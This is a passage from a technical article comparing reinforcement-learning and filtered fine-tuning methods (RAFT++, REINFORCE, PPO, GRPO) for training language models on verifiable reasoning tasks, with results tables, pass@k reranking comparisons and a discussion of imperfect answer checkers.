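| RAFT++ | No | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| REINFORCE | Yes | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | Yes | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | Yes | 56.3% | 28.4% |

Plain RAFT scored within about a point of PPO on both models, and RAFT++ scored higher than PPO. GRPO beat RAFT++ by 0.2 points on one model and 0.8 on the other. The averages have no error bars, so the 0.2-point gap may be noise.

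The learning curves differed more than the final scores. RAFT++ improved faster than GRPO at first, but it slowed markedly around iteration 100 and GRPO overtook it. Meanwhile, the entropy of RAFT++'s outputs fell much more quickly. Xiong and colleagues attributed this pattern to a loss of exploration: a model that trains only on its successes increasingly repeats the approaches it already knows and finds fewer new ones. Training on wrong answers counteracts this by making failed approaches less likely. When the team loosened the limit on increases in probability, which lets rare words become likely faster, the Llama model's entropy fell less and RAFT++ did better late in training, so this change can provide part of the benefit of training on wrong answers.

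Wrong answers could also do harm in this experiment, where REINFORCE gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. If all four answers to a problem are wrong, the update makes all four less likely without any indication of what would be better. On the Llama model, removing such problems improved REINFORCE more than any other single change, while removing problems with four correct answers did little. GRPO drops both kinds of problem automatically, because it scores each answer relative to the others in its group, which gives zero when all the answers score the same. Xiong and colleagues concluded that this filtering was the main source of GRPO's advantage over REINFORCE.

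One of the paper's results fits that conclusion badly. Subtracting the group's average from REINFORCE's rewards also reduces an all-wrong group's contribution to zero, but that version drifted further from the starting model and earned no more reward. Either something besides removing all-wrong groups matters, or single runs are too noisy to tell these variants apart.

### The same prompts and the same checker

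In the October preprint *Is It RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) tested a form of filtered fine-tuning that draws all its samples once, before training. The aim was to find out whether GRPO's advantage comes from the prompts it effectively learns from. If it does, another method with the same prompts should catch up.

The task consists of synthetic arithmetic puzzles. One asks for the multiples of 8 between 3 and 51, has the solver square each and reverse its digits, and wants the median of the results, which is 652. A program works out every answer exactly. The model was Qwen3-4B-Base, a small pretrained model from Alibaba, and both methods trained it with LoRA. There were three sets of training prompts:

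- 100 easy ones, which the untrained model solved in at least six of eight attempts;
- 100 of mixed difficulty, about a third each easy, medium and hard;
- 73 "curated" ones, the mixed prompts that the untrained model solved at least once in eight attempts but not every time.

Filtered fine-tuning drew 192 answers per prompt from the untrained model and kept the correct ones. For 100 prompts, that is 19,200 answers, the same number GRPO sampled in 300 steps of 64 fresh answers. Chaudhry used 27 runs to tune filtered fine-tuning but did not tune GRPO, which used a single recipe adapted from the researchers who had designed the task, so any bias from tuning favored filtered fine-tuning. Each method ran with three random seeds on each prompt set. The table shows accuracy at temperature zero on 300 new puzzles, where the untrained model scored 67.3%.

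| Training prompts | Filtered fine-tuning | GRPO | GRPO's lead (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9% | 74.3% | 8.4 (4.8 to 12.1) |
| Mixed | 69.6% | 78.8% | 9.2 (4.8 to 13.7) |
| Curated | 66.9% | 77.8% | 10.9 (6.7 to 15.1) |

Chaudhry registered only the curated comparison before training and added the other two after seeing the test results. The curated comparison is less evenly matched, since filtered fine-tuning had 14,016 answers for its 73 prompts and GRPO had 19,200. GRPO's extra samples are unlikely to explain the 10.9-point lead, because the leads were similar on the other sets, where the sample budgets were equal. Even with equal samples, the methods used different amounts of compute. On the mixed prompts, training runs took 27 GPU-hours for GRPO and 7 for filtered fine-tuning, excluding the latter's tuning runs and initial sampling. On the easy prompts, filtered fine-tuning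 took longer, at 21 hours against 16.

Filtered fine-tuning barely changed accuracy at temperature zero, so GRPO's lead over it is about as large as GRPO's gain over the untrained model. At temperature 1.0, filtered fine-tuning raised accuracy from 42.5% to between 51% and 54%. GRPO reached 70% to 77% when it rewarded correct answers, but a control run that rewarded any clearly stated final answer, right or wrong, still reached 60.3%. Much of the gain from filtered fine-tuning may therefore have come from teaching the model to finish and state an answer.

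The length limit is the main technical complication. Answers still unfinished after 4,352 tokens scored zero, and GRPO's models wrote longer answers. Averaged within each prompt set, they hit the limit on 3% to 9% of the test puzzles, compared with 2% to 3% for filtered fine-tuning. When Chaudhry counted every unfinished answer from filtered fine-tuning as right and every one from GRPO as wrong, GRPO still led by 6.0 to 7.8 points. When the two curated models could write twice as much, GRPO's lead grew to 15.0 points, so the limit probably hid part of its advantage. On a harder test set with longer number ranges, GRPO hit the limit on 20% to 55% of puzzles. Chaudhry drew no conclusion from that set, and the experiment doesn't show whether the advantage carries over to harder problems.

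### Failures, fresh samples and easy prompts

GRPO differed from filtered fine-tuning in several ways at once, and the experiment only partly separates their effects. One difference that may matter is the balance of the training data. Chaudhry kept every correct answer, so most came from prompts that the untrained model usually solved. In the mixed set, the 34 hard prompts contributed 595 of the 7,961 kept answers, about 17 each, while the other 66 contributed about 112 each.

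GRPO weights prompts differently from filtered fine-tuning. If a share p of the eight answers to a prompt is correct, GRPO gives the correct ones a combined positive weight proportional to √(p(1 − p)). This weight is the same whether one or seven of the eight answers are correct, and it is zero when all eight are. Filtered fine-tuning gives a prompt with seven correct answers seven times as much weight as a prompt with one.

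This imbalance is consistent with GRPO making its largest gains on hard puzzles. On the 100 hard test puzzles, the untrained model scored 29%, filtered fine-tuning 23% to 30%, and GRPO 41% to 58%. Chaudhry suggested that limiting the number of answers kept per prompt might narrow the gap, but didn't test this. A limit probably wouldn't close the gap, because GRPO still led by 8.4 points when both methods trained only on easy prompts and there were no hard prompts to neglect.

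Curating the prompts didn't help either. Filtered fine-tuning on the prompts with mixed outcomes scored 2.7 points below the same method on the full mixed set, although Chaudhry had predicted that training on those prompts would recover most of GRPO's advantage. The drop is too small to show that curation hurts, because rerunning the same model on a different machine changed accuracy by up to 2.3 points.

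Fresh samples may also explain part of the gap. As a model improves, answers sampled from an earlier version stop representing what it would now write, including its current mistakes. Repeated passes over a fixed set also teach the model the particular wordings in that set. In an added experiment, Chaudhry split the sampling for the curated prompts into three rounds, with the second and third drawn from the model trained in the previous round. Accuracy rose from 66.9% to 70.1%, recovering 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap. This estimate is rough, with an interval of 0.2 to 6.2 points, and the three-round version also took more optimizer steps and trained on more answers.

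Three rounds are far fewer than GRPO's 300, so 3.2 points may understate the value of fresh samples, and the results of Xiong and colleagues suggest that it does. Their filtered methods sampled new answers in every iteration, using a much larger set of problems, and RAFT++ ended within a point of GRPO without learning from any wrong answer. Chaudhry's main version sampled once and made several passes over answers to at most 100 prompts. The two papers therefore don't contradict each other. The large gap appeared with stale samples and few prompts, though no experiment has varied the two separately.

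Filtered fine-tuning discards wrong answers, while GRPO uses them to lower the probability of whatever led to them. When a model usually succeeds, GRPO weights the rare failures heavily. If seven of eight answers are correct, it pushes the wrong one down seven times as hard as it pushes each correct one up. According to Chaudhry's review of earlier work, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested the two kinds of feedback separately. Reinforcing only correct answers improved first-attempt accuracy but reduced the share of problems solved within many attempts, while penalizing only wrong answers often matched GRPO. This agrees with the results of Xiong and colleagues, where entropy fell faster in models trained only on successes.

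Chaudhry's remaining 7.7 points also reflect GRPO's larger learning rate and greater number of samples, so they can't all be credited to failures. The result comes from one synthetic task and one 4B model, and the three seeds of filtered fine-tuning shared a single draw of answers, which makes its results look steadier than they were. GRPO beat one well-tuned recipe for filtered fine-tuning, but a version that resampled at every step and balanced its prompts might have done much better.

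### Reranking with a perfect checker

Chaudhry's paper didn't include reranking as a method, but its data allow a comparison. The untrained model solved 98.0% of the first 100 test puzzles at least once in 64 attempts (pass@64). A reranker with a perfect checker would return a correct answer whenever the 64 contained one, so its accuracy on those puzzles would also be 98.0%. The best GRPO models scored about 78% to 79% on the full set of 300 puzzles, with a single answer to each.

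| Model | At least one correct in 8 | At least one correct in 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 80.3% | 98.0% |
| GRPO, easy prompts | 87.4% | 95.7% |
| GRPO, mixed prompts | 91.5% | 96.3% |
| GRPO, curated prompts | 92.7% | 96.7% |

With a perfect checker, about eight answers from the untrained model would do as well as one from a GRPO model. If the system stopped at the first correct answer, it would generate at most about eight answers per puzzle on average, even with 64 allowed, according to a bound calculated from the success rates at one, eight and 64 attempts. GRPO would still help a reranker considerably with up to eight attempts, but its advantage is gone at 64, where it trails by one or two points, a difference within the noise for 100 puzzles.

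Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better on the first attempt, but their base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. This held across several model families, in mathematics, programming and problems with images. On one benchmark with a 32B model, the base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. In a controlled test of six policy-gradient algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, the trained models' single-answer accuracy was 42.6 to 43.9 points below the share of problems the base model solved at least once in 256 attempts. The differences between algorithms were thus much smaller than their gap to perfect reranking.

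Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning had mostly made the model more likely to use solutions it could already find, and had made it lose some others. Nakano and colleagues had suspected that a loss of variety explained why reranking added so little to WebGPT's PPO model. To test whether more randomness would restore variety, Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the original model's. Given many attempts, it then solved slightly more problems than before, but still fewer than the original model. A small KL penalty left first-attempt accuracy about the same and made the success rate over 128 attempts much worse, although it might have been expected to preserve variety. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its original range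 when training follows a curriculum, a planned sequence of problems.

A model that makes many attempts at a problem with a short numerical answer can also reach it by a lucky guess. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest grade-school problems that the models had solved. For 24 of the 25 problems that the untrained model had solved, at least one solution was sound throughout. Guessing is therefore unlikely to explain most of the effect, though nobody has reported the same check for Chaudhry's puzzles.

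Yue and colleagues used the measure to explore what a model can do, and noted that best-of-n in practice may fail to pick a correct answer even when one is among the samples. The checker in these experiments compares answers with a key, so it only works on questions whose answers are already known. Some useful tasks have checkers that don't need a key, such as a program that verifies a formal proof. Unit tests for code come close if they cover the cases that matter. But most requests to an assistant have no such test. No program can certify that an explanation of inflation is accurate, clear and pitched at the right level, or that a letter of condolence is tactful, and people often disagree about which of two attempts is better.

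Even a slightly unreliable checker loses much of the benefit of filtering on hard questions. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 5% of the time, and the checker accepts every correct answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. Of every 10,000 answers, it accepts 500 correct ones and 475 wrong ones, so only 51% of the accepted answers are correct. Drawing more answers doesn't improve that figure. If the checker accepted 1% of the wrong answers, the figure would be 84%. A learned reward model can do worse, because its mistakes aren't random.
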